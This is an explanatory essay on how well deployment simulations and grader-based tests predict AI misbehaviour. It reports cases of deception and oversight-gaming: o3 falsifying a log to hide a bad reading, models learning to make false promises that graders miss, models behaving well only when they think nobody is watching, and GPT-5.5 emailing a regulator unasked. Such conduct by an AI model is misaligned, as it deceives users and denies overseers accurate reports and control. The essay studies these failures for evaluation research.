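Suppose all ten checkpoints make false promises in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the developer checks 200,000 replies from each. Each checkpoint should make about 20 false promises, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 (the square root of 20). The lowest of the ten counts will average about 13, so a developer who picks that checkpoint would forecast a rate of under 7 per 100,000 when the true rate is 10.

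The developer can remove this luck by replaying a new set of conversations with the chosen checkpoint before release, or by measuring real conversations after release.

The grader's mistakes are harder to remove. Suppose two checkpoints each make 20 false promises, one bluntly and the other vaguely. The grader catches 18 of the blunt ones and 8 of the vague ones, so the developer releases the vaguer model. After release, the same grader finds the same low rate, although users receive as many false promises as they would have from the other model. Someone would have to read a sample of replies, or use a grader that wasn't used to choose the model, to discover this.

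Training a model against the faults found in a simulation could have a larger effect than choosing among ten similar checkpoints, because training can change a model far more. The model may then make fewer false promises to users. But it may instead learn to make false promises that the grader misses, and the next simulation would show the same improvement in both cases.

When developers catch misbehaviour in real use, they turn it into tests and then improve their models' scores on those tests. In a March 2026 post on metagaming, or reasoning about oversight, OpenAI warns that this could repeatedly favour models that misbehave only when they think nobody is watching.

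These concerns about selection rest on argument rather than measurement, and the post's data show how hard they are to settle. In one scenario, OpenAI's o3 could falsify a log to hide a bad reading. Its rate of misconduct there fell from 95.2% late in the training meant to improve its abilities to 0.7% at release, and its metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

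### Do everyday faults predict serious ones?

Sheahan and Carroll's comparison of WildChat with Petri offers some evidence that models with fewer everyday faults also behave better when the stakes are high. In a Petri audit, one AI model leads another through an invented scenario, often designed to test for serious misconduct such as deception or undermining human oversight. If the pattern holds, developers could learn something about rare, serious failures from common, minor ones.

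Eleven models had both a WildChat result and a published Petri score. The rank correlation between the two was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order, even though the WildChat conversations were short, ordinary chats from 2023 and 2024 and the Petri ones were long, invented emergencies.

Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations for why results from ordinary chats agree with Petri's overall scores, and don't claim to know which is right. Ordinary chats may show a general tendency to behave well that carries over to high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, so both tests measure much the same everyday quality. The agreement would then be little evidence of how models behave when the stakes are high.

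It seems at least as likely that much of the agreement comes from newer models doing better on both tests. A more informative comparison would use models released at about the same time and Petri's scores for one serious kind of misconduct, such as undermining oversight, instead of its overall score.

Petri is also an imperfect guide to how models behave in real high-stakes situations, because models can usually recognise its audits. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit 10% of the time and GPT-5.5 chose it 1% of the time, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell the difference. Having the auditing model revise each of its actions using feedback from the model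 under test raised the figures to 26% and 6%.

In the more realistic audits, scores for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work, although it had refused when the original audits made the harm obvious. GPT-5.5 had scored badly in the original audits largely because it took drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits didn't create the conditions that prompted those steps. A model's place in a Petri ranking can therefore depend on how the scenarios are written, so even near-perfect agreement with one set of Petri scores is limited evidence about serious misconduct in real use.

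### What follows from a low fault rate?

Low fault rates are reasonable evidence that a model will treat most users well in conversations like those tested, because real people wrote the prompts, GPT-5.2 seldom recognised the replays as tests, and developers can check their forecasts after release. An optimist might also argue that a model with bad aims would surely reveal them somewhere in 700,000 conversations.

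These tests are likely to miss failures that ordinary conversations rarely give a model the opportunity to commit. Suppose a model would abuse its access to something valuable 1% of the time when it believed nobody was watching. If one conversation in 1,000 offered such an opportunity, 700,000 conversations would contain about 700 opportunities and seven abuses. The chance of seeing no abuses would be e^(−7), or less than 0.1%, so seeing none would be strong evidence that the model doesn't behave this way. If only one conversation in a million offered the opportunity, the expected number of abuses would be 0.007, and the test would almost certainly find none even if the model did behave this way.

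A sceptic would say that in chats about recipes and cover letters, a model that is honest on principle will give the same replies as one that is honest only because it expects someone to check. A clean record in such chats therefore doesn't distinguish between the two. But it isn't evidence of hidden aims either, so the sceptic can't conclude from it that the model probably has them.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make a different objection, which doesn't depend on hidden aims. They write a deployed system's behaviour as

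B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S is everything built around the model (its instructions, memory, tools and interface), and C is the context, including who uses the system and who oversees it. Suppose two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on the model's first answer, while the other requires the model to ask about the patient's medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The second system may be much safer, but no test of M alone can show this, because M is the same in both.

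The researchers also tested three models in four set-ups, using 180 transcripts. They rated how well each model helped users check its answers, on a scale from 0 to 2. When the instructions explicitly asked for such help, Claude Opus 4.7's average rose from 0.42 to 2.00, but GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. The test was small, with about 15 transcripts per model in each set-up. Claude's improvement is unsurprising, since the instructions asked for it. GPT-4o's result is more useful because it suggests that a safeguard that works with one model may have no effect on another.

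Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the measures companies use to monitor their finished products, such as task completion and how many users return, show whether a product meets the company's goals, not whether it helps people notice mistakes. The A/B tests of the flattering GPT-4o update had a similar weakness.

Deployment simulation partly answers the objection, because OpenAI runs the unreleased model in a close copy of ChatGPT instead of testing it alone. But a bank might give the same model different instructions and access to customers' accounts. A low fault rate in ChatGPT would be a poor guide to how the bank's system behaves, so the bank would need to replay conversations with its own customers to find out.
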